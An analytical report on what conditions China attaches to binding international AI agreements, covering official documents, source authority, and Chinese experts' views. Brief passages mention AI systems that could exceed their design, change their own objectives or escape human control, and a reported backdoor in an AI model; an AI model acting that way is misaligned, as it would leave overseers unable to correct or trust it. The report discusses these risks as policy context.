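# China's conditions for binding international AI agreements

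## What a binding AI agreement is and who speaks for China

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and they have no treaty with each other about it. Since October 2023 the Chinese government has called for global rules on AI, and Chinese officials have attached conditions to that call. They want the United Nations to hold the central role, every country to have an equal right to develop AI, and Washington to lift its controls on chip exports. It is much less clear whether Beijing would refuse to sign anything until other governments meet these conditions, or might give some of them up for a good enough offer. To judge this, readers need to know what sort of agreement is at stake and whose words to count. A statement from Xi Jinping, China's president and the head of its ruling Communist Party, carries far more weight than the same statement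 on social media.

### Binding agreements and political commitments

*Binding and Non-Binding Agreements* (Hollis, 2020), a set of guidelines for the Organization of American States, defines an international agreement as a set of commitments about future behaviour to which the participants mutually consent. It classifies agreements by what gives them force. Law governs a binding agreement, which is a treaty if that law is international law. A political commitment rests only on politics or morality. A government that breaks a political commitment loses trust and perhaps the other side's cooperation, but it does not break the law, as it would by breaking a treaty.

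One treaty specifically on AI already exists. In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of European states, opened for signature a Framework Convention on AI and human rights, democracy and the rule of law. According to the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026), the convention had 21 signatures by its second anniversary, including that of the United States. The European Union became its first party when it ratified the convention in May 2026. Signing mostly declares an intention, and a signatory takes on the obligations when it ratifies, so nobody had accepted the convention's obligations during its first twenty months.

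Xi and President Donald Trump made a political commitment on AI during Xi's state visit to the United States in September 2026. Their governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a communication channel for AI-related incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency, described this as a consensus and mentioned no treaty. In November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. If one government fails to use the channel during an incident, the other can complain but has no legal claim.

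The line between binding and non-binding agreements is not always easy to find. Hollis warned that no particular wording makes a text a treaty, and that governments apply different tests. Under US federal regulations, published on eCFR, an agreement is binding only if the parties intend it to have legal and not merely political effect. Fife's *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* (2026) reports that the drafting committee of the UN's International Law Commission has provisionally defined a non-binding agreement as a written agreement between states or international organisations that "as such" creates no rights or obligations under international law. The committee chose "as such" because a non-binding text can still matter legally later, for instance as evidence of how states understand a treaty they have already joined. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements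 (Part I)* describes non-binding instruments as a way to set out the expected terms of later agreements and as a source of moral and political pressure to comply.

An agreement can be binding without being strict. Hollis rejected Colombia's proposal to define a treaty by the obligations it generates, because some treaties do other things, such as setting up an organisation. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including China, signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) describes as an independent intergovernmental body. A state can join such a body without accepting limits on any AI model, so China's signature alone is weak evidence that it would accept them.

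### Preconditions, principles and bargaining demands

A precondition is something a government says others must meet before it will negotiate or sign. Chinese officials often state general principles that sound like preconditions. In August 2026, for example, Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's coordinator for AI, told a meeting in Xi'an that China had always supported the UN as the primary channel for governing AI, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2026). Sun was stating a preference and did not say what China would do if serious talks went ahead elsewhere.

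Yuyuantantian, a social media account of the state broadcaster CCTV, insisted in a post of 30 August 2026 that the United States prove that its AI companies face the same safety, disclosure and audit rules before any "substantive" discussions with China, as Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reported. This has the form of a precondition, because a named party must do a named thing before a named step. A bargaining demand does not have to be met before a named step. One side makes it during a negotiation and may trade it away, or settle for part of it, while the talks continue.

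China's conduct is better evidence than its wording of whether a condition is a precondition, a principle or a demand, because negotiators have every reason to make a demand sound like a precondition. If China stays away from talks or withholds its signature until the other side meets the condition, and then joins or signs, it was a real precondition. If China goes ahead without the condition being met, it was a principle or a demand, whatever officials called it.

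The August terms were tested in this way almost at once. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), dated 21 September, reported that the two governments' teams had discussed AI at a round of trade consultations. Three days later, commerce ministry spokesperson He Yadong confirmed that this was the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), which covered his briefing, does not report him mentioning any American proof of the kind the post had called for.

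Still, the test is rough. "Substantive" is vague, and Beijing could class the September round as preliminary. A government may also be willing to talk before its condition is met but not to sign, so the question has to be answered separately for talks and for signing. Refusals are ambiguous too, because a government that dislikes a text for other reasons can use an unmet condition as its excuse. The best evidence would come from cases where the condition changes and little else does.

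### Ranking the Chinese sources

How much a Chinese statement counts depends on who issues it, so one could object that a social media account like Yuyuantantian cannot set conditions for the state. Alice Miller, a former CIA analyst of Chinese politics, held that a comment's authority depends on its issuer's place in the institutional hierarchy. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) turned this rule into a guide for journalists. Applied to AI, the rule gives roughly this order, from most to least authoritative.

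1. Leaders' speeches. Xi stands above everyone else, including the premier, Li Qiang. Li announced the WAICO proposal in July 2025, but Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) gave special weight to Xi's repetition of it that November, as the first time the top leader had formally put it to a multilateral summit. Sun Xiaobo, for his part, called Xi's speech at the July 2026 World AI Conference one of "paramount guiding significance".
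2. White papers of the State Council, China's cabinet. The most recent one to bear on AI is a paper on global governance from June 2026.
3. Foreign ministry documents. The 2023 Initiative, China's basic statement of principles on governing AI, ranks above an ordinary ministry paper because Xi announced it.
4. Ministry spokespeople. Their words are official and often thin. On 28 September 2026 the foreign ministry's Guo Jiakun offered that China was willing to maintain communication with the United States on AI, as reported in CGTN's *China says it is willing to maintain communication with US on AI* (2026).
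5. State-affiliated newspapers and media accounts.
6. Research institutes with government ties.
7. Individual scholars writing under their own names.

Sources on the fifth rung vary widely in authority. An editorial in People's Daily represents the views of the party's Central Committee and belongs much higher up. Articles there under the pen name Zhong Sheng, a homophone for "voice of China", are harder to place. Michael Swaine of the Carnegie Endowment first treated them as quasi-authoritative and later demoted them to the upper end of the non-authoritative. The South China Morning Post described a People's Daily commentary of June 2026, which warned against an "AI Iron Curtain", as one of Beijing's clearest statements on AI and the United States, but it did not give the byline, which readers need to judge the commentary's authority. Global Times, a tabloid under the same newspaper group,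 is a commercial venture, and Miller considered nothing in it authoritative. It can report an official's words accurately, as it did with He Yadong's, but their authority comes from the ministry.

Research institutes are also hard to interpret because some are close to the leadership but don't speak for it. According to *Lost in Translation* (Garcia, 2026), the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations is a research arm of the Ministry of State Security and writes for the party commission that sets foreign policy. On the day Trump landed in Beijing in May 2026, the institute published a report describing relations with the United States as a "strategic stalemate", Mao Zedong's term for the middle phase of a long war. Neither Xi nor the foreign ministry used the phrase in the following weeks. Garcia takes this as a sign that the idea belongs to the security services' private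 analysis. But it is equally consistent with the leadership having read the report and not adopted its language, so the report is good evidence of the institute's thinking but not of policy.

English translations can also mislead. *'Translators and traitors'* (Bell, 2022) found that the foreign ministry's English versions vary in quality and sometimes differ from the Chinese, perhaps deliberately. Garcia found a similar difference in the institute's report, where the English describes struggle as "a tool for cooperation and stability" and the Chinese refers to seeking cooperation through struggle. When a condition depends on a single phrase, the Chinese text is the one to check.

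### Why a Yuyuantantian post is a signal

CCTV started Yuyuantantian in 2019, during the trade war with the United States, and Bloomberg describes it as an account that often signals official policy thinking. That description is reasonable. The account's editors work for the state, and they published terms for a dialogue less than four weeks before Xi's visit, when Chinese officials were still seeking clarity on the agenda. It is hard to believe the editors did so against the leadership's wishes. The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss told The China Project that early commentary of this type indicates domestic pressure on the government, though the government is allowing that pressure. Such commentary also marks out what people in China may say in public.

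The post's argument was not new, either. Months earlier, Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, a newsletter article by a participant in unofficial talks between Chinese and American experts, reported that some Chinese people thought that if the United States was truly worried about AI, it should first strengthen its rules at home. By August the idea had moved from the least authoritative level of sources to a state media account.

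It had not become policy, though. No ministry put its name to the post, so the government was free to ignore it, and in public officials more or less did. On 7 September, asked whether AI talks would take place, the Chinese side said only that the two countries were in communication on AI, according to 李 (2026), in *中美将举行人工智能对话？* ("Will China and the US hold an AI dialogue?"). The August terms are best taken as a position Beijing was willing to suggest without committing to it.

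### Models and chips

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, such as Mythos, which the American company Anthropic at first released only to a small group of vetted users. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone can then download, run and alter the model, and the developer cannot take it back.

Chip export controls are American rules that restrict sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. A Chinese analysis from Fudan University traces how the United States extended them from chips to equipment, software and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on. The United States has also loosened some of them. According to another Fudan article, Secretary of State Marco Rubio acknowledged in May 2026 that Trump had announced the sale of certain chips to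 China.

### Main events since October 2023

- October 2023: Xi announces the 2023 Initiative.
- 1 November 2023: China, the United States and other governments endorse the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in Britain.
- May 2024: American and Chinese officials hold their first intergovernmental dialogue on AI, in Geneva.
- 5 September 2024: The Council of Europe opens its AI convention for signature.
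- 16 November 2024: Xi and President Joe Biden affirm that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- 11 February 2025: China signs the statement of the Paris AI summit, and the United States declines.
- 26 July 2025: Li Qiang proposes WAICO in Shanghai, and China publishes the 2025 Action Plan, a 13-point document on governing AI.
- 1 November 2025: Xi puts the WAICO proposal to Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea.
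- May 2026: Trump visits Beijing and agrees with Xi on a government-level AI dialogue.
- 17 June 2026: The State Council presents its white paper on global governance.
- 16 July 2026: 29 countries sign the WAICO agreement in Shanghai.
- 30 August 2026: Yuyuantantian publishes its terms for "substantive" AI talks.
- September 2026: The two governments' teams hold a first AI dialogue within their trade consultations.
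- 23–25 September 2026: Xi visits the United States, and the two sides agree on an incident channel and a further round of AI talks in November.
- 11 November 2026: Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026) reports Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's statement that work on the new round has begun.
- 17 November 2026: EconoTimes lists the November round as still to come.

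## What the 2023 Initiative and the 2025 Action Plan ask for

The 2023 Initiative has three opening paragraphs and eleven proposals. Xi announced it in October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum, a summit for the partner countries of China's overseas infrastructure programme. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the official English version as *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). Within days, China's ambassador to the UN asked the Secretary-General to circulate the Initiative in the General Assembly (Zhang, 2023, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*). The 2025 Action Plan is longer and more practical, and it leaves out the 2023 text's complaints plainly aimed at the United States.

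The proposals have a serious argument behind them. AI's risks cross borders, so rules that leave out some countries will have gaps. Governments are more likely to keep rules they helped to write, and a country that cannot get AI has little reason to accept limits on it. If the leading country writes the rules while blocking others' access to the technology, the rules will look like a way to protect its lead. On this view, equal rights and a universal forum would make global rules work, whether or not they also serve China's interests. The State Council Information Office's June 2026 white paper, *More Just and Equitable Global Governance*, comes close to this reasoning in arguing that only equal participation builds the political trust that lets rules "rest on solid legal ground".

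Part of the argument has support outside China. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Shanghai AI conference in July 2026 that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" could not govern AI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). But a government can agree that every country deserves a say in governing AI and still refuse to sell some of them hardware with military uses. China's reply is in the Initiative's last proposal, which demands "equal rights, equal opportunities, and equal rules". By that standard, a country with a say but no computing power would have the rights without the opportunities.

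### The 2023 Initiative by clause

The sovereignty clause covers cross-border AI products and services. Providers should respect the other country's sovereignty and "strictly abide by their laws", and nobody should use AI to manipulate public opinion or to intervene in other countries' "social systems and social order". The clause would bind Chinese exporters as well as American ones, and it would help a small state when a foreign AI company ignores its courts. It would also give a government that censors political speech a reason to object to any foreign chatbot that doesn't censor it.

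Two clauses later, the Initiative says all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI "regardless of their size, strength, or social system". China then opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to obstruct other countries' AI, and disrupting the supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". The clause names no country and mentions neither chips nor export controls. Three months earlier, in *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*, Zhang (2023) had made the same complaint more bluntly, accusing "a certain developed country" of building exclusive small clubs and creating technological barriers in pursuit of technological hegemony.

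The Initiative makes substantive safety proposals, none of which depends on American behaviour. It proposes a tiered system of testing based on risk levels. Developers should make their systems more explainable and predictable, ensure that AI "always remains under human control", and produce technologies that people can review, monitor and trace. Zhang had made the same point in July, when he said he wanted humanity to keep the ability to press a stop button at critical moments. The Initiative also asks all countries, "especially major countries", to be prudent about military AI.

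The clause on procedure is harder to reconcile with binding rules. China wants "consensus-based decision-making", a gradual approach and "full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries". If consensus means everyone must agree, one government can block a rule. Any common limit on frontier models would also have to override some national differences to have any effect. A defender could argue, probably correctly, that a rule imposed on China or the United States against its will would not last long anyway, but the clause still favours general texts that each government applies in its own way.

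Finally, China supports "discussions within the United Nations framework" about establishing an international institution to govern AI. The clause does not give the institution any powers or commit China to joining.

### Differences in the Chinese version of the Initiative

The foreign ministry's Chinese text differs from the English in several places and is harsher in most of them. The Chinese opposes "maliciously" (恶意) obstructing other countries' AI development and "maliciously" cutting off the global AI supply chain, and the English omits the word both times. Where the English opposes using "AI technologies" to manipulate opinion, the Chinese opposes exploiting superiority in AI technology (技术优势), which refers more clearly to the leading power. On sovereignty, the Chinese also requires providers to accept the jurisdiction of the other country's laws (接受他国法律管辖), which the English omits.

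The word "maliciously" in the Chinese text makes the tone harsher but narrows the claim. Taken literally, the English version covers any unilateral coercive measure that disrupts the supply chain, while the Chinese covers only malicious disruption. A government could therefore defend its own restrictions as not malicious. China has such restrictions, including new regulations on exports of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) that took effect in December 2024.

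### What the 2025 Action Plan keeps and drops

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the official English text of the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025). Most of the plan's 13 points concern development, including industry, infrastructure, data, energy and public services. The table compares the plan with the 2023 Initiative on the subjects that matter for an international agreement.

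| Subject | 2023 Initiative | 2025 Action Plan |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations | Supports discussions "within the United Nations framework" on a new institution | Calls the UN "the main channel"; backs a UN scientific panel and a UN dialogue on AI |
| Right to AI | "equal rights to develop and use AI" for all countries | No equal-rights clause; help for the Global South in "truly accessing and utilizing AI" |
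| Barriers | Opposes "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" | "reduce and remove technology barriers" |
| Blocs | Opposes "ideological lines" and "exclusive groups" | Nothing |
| Sovereignty | Providers obey local law; no interference in social systems | "respecting for national sovereignty and developmental differences" |
| Control of AI | AI "always remains under human control" | "safety and controllability", without the word "human" |
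| Safety testing | Testing and management by risk level | The same, plus sharing of risk information, emergency response and mutual recognition of safety assessments |
| Military AI | Prudence, especially from major countries | Nothing |

The 2025 Action Plan is firmer on the UN than the 2023 Initiative. In 2023 China supported discussing an institution. By 2025 it supported two particular bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and wanted them to start work early. The UN is the main channel but not the only one, since Li Qiang proposed WAICO on the day the plan came out. The section on the UN covers how China has handled the two channels in practice.

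The Action Plan mentions chips only once, when its point on saving energy refers to low-power chips. Its closest reference to export controls is the phrase about technology barriers, halfway through a list of ways to promote innovation. Another point calls for the open flow of "non-sensitive technology resources", which implies that some technology is sensitive and need not flow freely. American export controls rest on the same premise, although the two governments would disagree widely about which technology is sensitive.

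The 2025 Action Plan proposes mutual recognition of safety assessments, which generally means that one country accepts another's test results so that developers need not repeat the same tests in every market. This depends on trusting the other country's tests, whereas verification is for cases where that trust is missing. The plan lists the proposal under capacity building, next to joint laboratories and training programmes, among the things that leading countries might do for developing ones. Mutual recognition could still be useful between China and the United States, because each would have to learn how the other tests its models.

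### Why the wording became softer

One explanation is that China was not the only author. Just Security's *The AI Action Plans* points out that the plan came from the Shanghai conference and not directly from the Chinese government. Liu's China Daily commentary, *A new paradigm* (2025), describes it as "jointly initiated by China and global partners", and a column on LINE Today also describes a joint release with international partners. Partners who trade with Washington might well have objected to a line about coercive measures. But China has treated the plan as its own. The United Nations' *Carta de fecha 30 de julio de 2025 dirigida al Secretario General* (2025) records that China sent the text to the UN within days, and the June 2026 white paper lists the plan among China's own proposals.

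Timing may also help explain why the plan contains no list of grievances. ANSI's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025) notes that it appeared a few days after the White House published its own AI plan. According to Just Security, the American document emphasised dominance and deal-making, while Beijing presented itself as the champion of multilateralism. Listing grievances would have weakened that contrast.

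The change of genre probably explains more. The Initiative is a statement of principles, and the column on LINE Today presents the plan as a step from shared values to shared actions. The word "oppose" occurs four times in the Initiative and nowhere in the plan, so the drafters seem to have removed objections of every kind. One of the four objections was to the theft and illegal collection of personal information, which no government defends in public. A concession to Washington on chips would have given the drafters no reason to remove that one.

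Beijing probably had not changed its position. In November 2025, four months after publishing the softer Action Plan, it submitted the 2023 Initiative again in a contribution to the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development (China, 2025). It would be unlikely to have done so if it had given up the older demands. The absence of a demand from the Action Plan is therefore poor evidence that China has dropped it.

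### No treaty and no inspections

The English texts of the Initiative and the Action Plan do not contain the words "treaty" or "binding", and neither proposes inspections. The Chinese originals, including the Action Plan as published by Huanqiu, also lack the usual words for a treaty (条约), binding force (约束力) and verification (核查). The closest term in the Action Plan is 契约 ("compact"), which is part of the names of two UN political commitments, the Pact for the Future and the Global Digital Compact.

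The Initiative asks for AI that people can review and monitor, and the Chinese word for "review" (审核) can also mean "audit". But the clause is about how developers should build their systems and does not say who would review them. Review by a Chinese regulator could satisfy it without any foreigner seeing a model. Both documents call for respecting or complying with international law, but neither proposes adding to it.

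China has experience of inspections in other fields. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, a November 2025 white paper from the State Council Information Office, reports that China had received 701 on-site inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention by the end of 2024, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites. On nuclear weapons, however, the paper says that each country should practise transparency voluntarily and according to its own conditions. Neither the Initiative nor the Action Plan shows which of these approaches Beijing would prefer for AI.

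The 2023 Initiative and the 2025 Action Plan set out China's terms for global governance of AI in general, not for a treaty. Most of their requests could be met through political commitments, technical standards and aid. Readers have to infer what China would require before accepting legal limits.

### Four kinds of clause

The clauses fall into groups according to what would have to change for China to get what it wants, and some fit more than one group.

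- Conditions on the forum: the UN as main channel, the UN panel and dialogue, an institution discussed within the UN, decisions by consensus, and a larger voice for developing countries.
- Conditions on the content of rules: respect for sovereignty and local law, equal rights and equal rules for every country, testing by risk level, human control, and room for national differences.
- Conditions on the other side's conduct: no exclusive groups or ideological lines, no technological monopolies or unilateral coercive measures, and fewer technology barriers.
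- General aims: AI for good, ethics, privacy, non-discrimination, open source, sustainable energy use, and help for poorer countries.

Almost every government could already sign up to the general aims, so they are not useful as conditions. The conditions on content would have to be negotiated. China could refuse to sign a text that lacks them, but nobody can meet them until a text exists. A condition on where negotiations take place could apply before talks begin, because a government can refuse to negotiate anywhere but at the UN.

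The clauses on conduct would make the most natural preconditions, because Washington could lift a chip control or let Beijing join a group before any talks begin, and everyone could see whether it had. China phrased these clauses the most sharply in 2023 and almost entirely left them out in 2025. It attached no consequence to them in either document. "We oppose" expresses disapproval without committing China to stay away from talks or refuse to sign until the practice stops.

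Chinese officials use the phrase "equal development rights" in two ways. Sometimes they mean a rule within an agreement, which would forbid terms that let one country build what another may not. At other times they are complaining about American conduct and mean that Washington should stop blocking China now. The two governments could settle the first in a negotiation, while the second would have the United States act before it gets anything in return. The later section on development rights covers what each would require of chip controls.

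### The two white papers

The arms control white paper, published four months after the Action Plan, returned to the harder language. Its section on military AI opposes "drawing ideological lines and overextending the concept of national security", and commits China to eliminating "deliberately created sci-tech barriers". Its introduction to the emerging fields, which include outer space, cyberspace and AI, adds that rules made by country blocs cannot replace universal norms or serve as an excuse for sanctions. The paper describes China's own export control system with some pride and objects only to the "abuse" of such controls, without saying who would decide whether a control is abusive.

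The same paper shows that Chinese officials ask for a legal instrument when they want one. On outer space, they call a "legally binding instrument" on arms control the fundamental solution, and China and Russia submitted a draft treaty in 2008. On cyberspace, they are more cautious and encourage new international legal instruments when conditions permit. On military AI, they support an "international mechanism" and a "governance framework based on broad consensus", but that section does not call for a legal instrument. These differences are unlikely to be careless drafting, since they appear in a single document, and they suggest that in late 2025 Beijing was not seeking a treaty even on the military uses of AI. Officials may have thought a treaty premature rather than undesirable, because the technology is newer and harder to define than a weapon in orbit.

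The June 2026 white paper covers global governance as a whole, including AI. It supports a "central role" for the UN in AI and restores the phrase "equal rights", which was missing from the Action Plan. It also calls for weapon systems to remain under human control and for countries to prevent an AI arms race. The paper attacks illegal unilateral sanctions and "small yards with high walls", a twist on an American slogan for narrow but strict technology controls. These criticisms are in the paper's general part, not its passages on AI, but they cover technology broadly, including AI.

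This paper's section on the international rule of law comes closer to calling for law than either of the AI documents. It urges countries to "put law in place" for new domains, namely the deep seas, the polar regions, outer space and cyberspace. In the next sentence, it says AI governance should "guard the red line of security and ethics". Whether the call for law extends to AI is unclear, and the ambiguity may be deliberate. Wang, a reporter for the South China Morning Post, read the paper as China's bid to champion rule-making in such fields, including AI.

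### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Xi opened the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026, the day after the WAICO signing. He organised his speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), around four observations, on openness, security, cultural diversity and global governance. He promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, and AI cooperation centres with six regional groups, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations.

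Xi reduced the complaint about American conduct to a single sentence, which called on countries to resist "overstretching" national security in AI and to oppose any country seeking its own security at the expense of others. The white papers use nearly the same wording for technology restrictions, so the reference to chip controls is easy to recognise. The sentence comes right after his call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems. He joined the two with "in the meantime" and did not make the safety measures conditional on a change in American policy. He did not use the phrases "unilateral coercive measures", "exclusive groups" or "equal rights", although he warned against a "new historical injustice in AI".

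A month after his government's white paper gave the UN a central role, Xi asked countries only to recognise its "important role". He may have wanted to leave room for WAICO, which he praised at much greater length, but one adjective in a ceremonial speech is weak evidence of a change in policy. The change in urgency is clearer, since the 2023 Initiative recommended a gradual approach and Xi now wanted a "consensus-based global governance framework at an early date". Like the earlier documents, the speech does not mention a treaty.

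Chinese ministries published more detailed texts in Shanghai that day. Xinhua's *China issues action plan on AI cooperation, development* (2026) describes a government plan with actions in eight areas, including data, computing power, and rules and standards. A separate plan on AI ethics, which the industry ministry helped to guide, works within the Global Digital Compact, according to CADE's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026). Johanna Costigan noted in a DigiChina forum of China specialists that the cyberspace regulator's new initiative on AI agents has a section on "respecting diverse governance models". China therefore still insists on national differences, though it no longer takes the gradual approach that once went with that position.

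In *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, her contribution to the same forum, Arcesati identified the speech as Xi's first known reference to a loss of control (失控) specific to AI. He had raised the danger in January, but about future technologies in general. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group saw "a subtle but meaningful posture shift" and linked it to China's progress in AI, since officials could treat the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged. But "control" has meant several things in Chinese policy, including political control and a preference for domestic technology, and Arcesati did not think the speech showed that China's leaders worry about the same failures as the international AI safety community.

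## What Chinese scholars and scientists say

Chinese officials have not said what legal limits on AI they would accept. Some Chinese scholars and scientists have come closer to saying it, but they disagree. Some want development to come first, and others regard American safety proposals as a way to hold China back. Some scholars want practical safety work to begin despite the distrust, and some scientists want firm international limits on the most dangerous systems. The same person can hold more than one of these views.

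### Development comes first

Senior Chinese experts rejected a general AI slowdown at the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum, which the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, Tsinghua University and the National University of Singapore held in Hong Kong on 2 December 2026. Two days earlier, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, had published essays about the pace of AI and disclosed that their companies had slowed some of their work. The South China Morning Post reported the experts' remarks on 3 December. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) and *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) relayed its report.

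Gao Wen directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI. "Development is paramount," he told the forum, and he opposed restricting AI "simply because of one concern or another". He made an exception for systems that could exceed their original design or change their own objectives.

Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, objected mainly to who would set the pace of AI development. He wanted evidence and market forces to decide it, not powerful people with vested interests. He argued that AI is an engineering system that people build, not an uncontrollable natural force. He compared it to civil aviation, where strict safety rules and innovation coexist, and called for mandatory incident reporting.

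Gao's exception is broad. Much of the discussion was about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little human involvement, and the panellists agreed that the industry is already dealing with it. Xue Lan, the Tsinghua professor who moderated, warned that leading companies might not know in advance when a model would cross the boundaries they had set for it. If he is right, a regulator could not tell which systems fall under Gao's exception without testing every frontier model and holding some back until the tests were done. That would slow development somewhat, though much less than the general slowdown Gao rejected.

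Gong's comparison with aviation would also make it hard for him to object in principle to binding international rules on AI. Regulators certify an airliner before it carries passengers, and international aviation operates under a treaty, the Chicago Convention of 1944. But neither Faisal nor Kanchwala reports him asking for a treaty on AI.

### American safety proposals as containment

Gong's remark about vested interests was milder than what other Chinese analysts had said in September. In an earlier essay, published on 12 September, Amodei had urged leading AI companies to slow down and supported chip export controls on China. Between 14 and 18 September, Global Times ran three articles quoting analysts who saw such proposals as an attempt to protect America's lead.

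Some Chinese experts attributed US calls to slow AI development to anxiety about competition. Ma Jihua, a telecom industry expert, told Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, that a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down. He predicted, "No company will actually slow down." Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, called the safety argument a "face-saving excuse" for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming lead. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a trade institute, thought Americans assumed that anyone who got ahead would push them down because that is how they would treat others.

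Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) added an economic argument. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, said the front-runners wanted to turn a short-term lead into lasting barriers. He also thought the timing suited Anthropic's planned share sale, because the company could present weaker growth as responsible leadership. Liu Dian of Fudan University argued that safety tests, audits and compliance rules cost established companies relatively little and would slow later entrants more. Liang Huaixin of the University of International Business and Economics thought Amodei's demands reflected a wish to preserve American "technological hegemony".

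These analysts have reason to question Amodei's motives. He asked for a slowdown and for chip controls in the same essay, so he clearly wanted the United States to stay ahead. The suspicion is not limited to China. Global Times quoted David Sacks, a former White House AI official, calling the proposal "regulatory capture". But Ma's prediction has not held up well. According to Faisal, Amodei disclosed in November that Anthropic had delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, partly to fix security problems. Six weeks is short, and the company may still gain from rules that hurt its rivals, but a company that only wanted to look responsible would not have needed to delay training.

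Liu's argument about latecomers is weaker than it looks, because China's leading developers are no longer far behind. Qi's own article cites a Stanford report that found a 2.7 percent performance gap between the best American and Chinese models. Even if a proposal serves its author's interests, it can still address a real danger. Global Times seems to accept this, since Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, wrote that naming a winner would not make the shared risks of AI disappear.

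The analysts called for open governance and coordination among major economies, but they didn't propose a rule or say on what terms China should agree to one. Global Times doesn't describe any of the analysts named here as an AI scientist, and its reporters chose whom to quote.

### Practical work despite the distrust

Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), accepts much of the complaint about American policy and draws a different conclusion from it. In an essay of 3 September 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, she argued that the two governments could start with narrow, practical work while they go on competing. She took three categories of risk from the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio:

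- Misuse by non-state actors, such as cyberattacks or biological attacks with the help of AI. The governments could identify critical infrastructure to protect and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. Xiao considers this the clearest opportunity for early cooperation.
- Malfunctions of advanced systems. A technical working group could meet regularly to compare evaluation methods, testing before release and incident reporting.
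- Systemic risks, including harm to children and effects on jobs and education. She thinks these may be the least politically sensitive.

Xiao also has conditions, but mild ones. She thinks official talks need a minimum of mutual confidence, and that governments could help by toning down the rhetoric of rivalry and avoiding new sanctions or technology restrictions right before a dialogue. Researchers also need safe venues, online or in third countries, where they can disagree openly without risking future travel or causing political trouble for their employers.

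Washington could meet these conditions without lifting any existing chip controls. Four days earlier, Yuyuantantian had asked Washington to prove that American companies face the same rules, which is much harder. Xiao also wrote that the steps would make progress easier, but did not say that China should stay away until Washington takes them.

She criticized both governments. Washington, she wrote, wants to discuss shared risks while it expands sanctions and export controls. Beijing "has yet to articulate publicly a clear agenda or specific objectives" for the dialogue, and so has let the United States shape much of the discussion. The lack of a clear public agenda helps explain why outsiders have trouble telling China's preconditions from demands it would trade away.

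Compliance would probably be a problem for Xiao's plan. A voluntary list of forbidden cyber activities is a political commitment that either government could break in secret. Her own examples show how little trust there is. A Chinese government database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned the model internally. Her proposals would still help each side learn how the other works, but they would not show whether the other side was complying.

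Her CISS colleague Sun Chenghao is similarly cautious about military AI. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), by Xiao, Sun and colleagues, he proposed building on Xi and Biden's 2024 affirmation of human control over nuclear weapons. China and the United States could ask Britain, France and Russia to adopt the same principle, and later extend it to other strategic weapons. Sun thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic. He would also avoid rushing into substantive military talks, because transparency and verification are difficult.

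### Scientists who want firm international limits

The Chinese scientists who most strongly support binding agreements have mostly done so in joint statements with Western colleagues. In October 2023, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin convened the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) with Bengio and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Yao won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and is a dean at Tsinghua. Zhang is a former president of the technology company Baidu and founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research.

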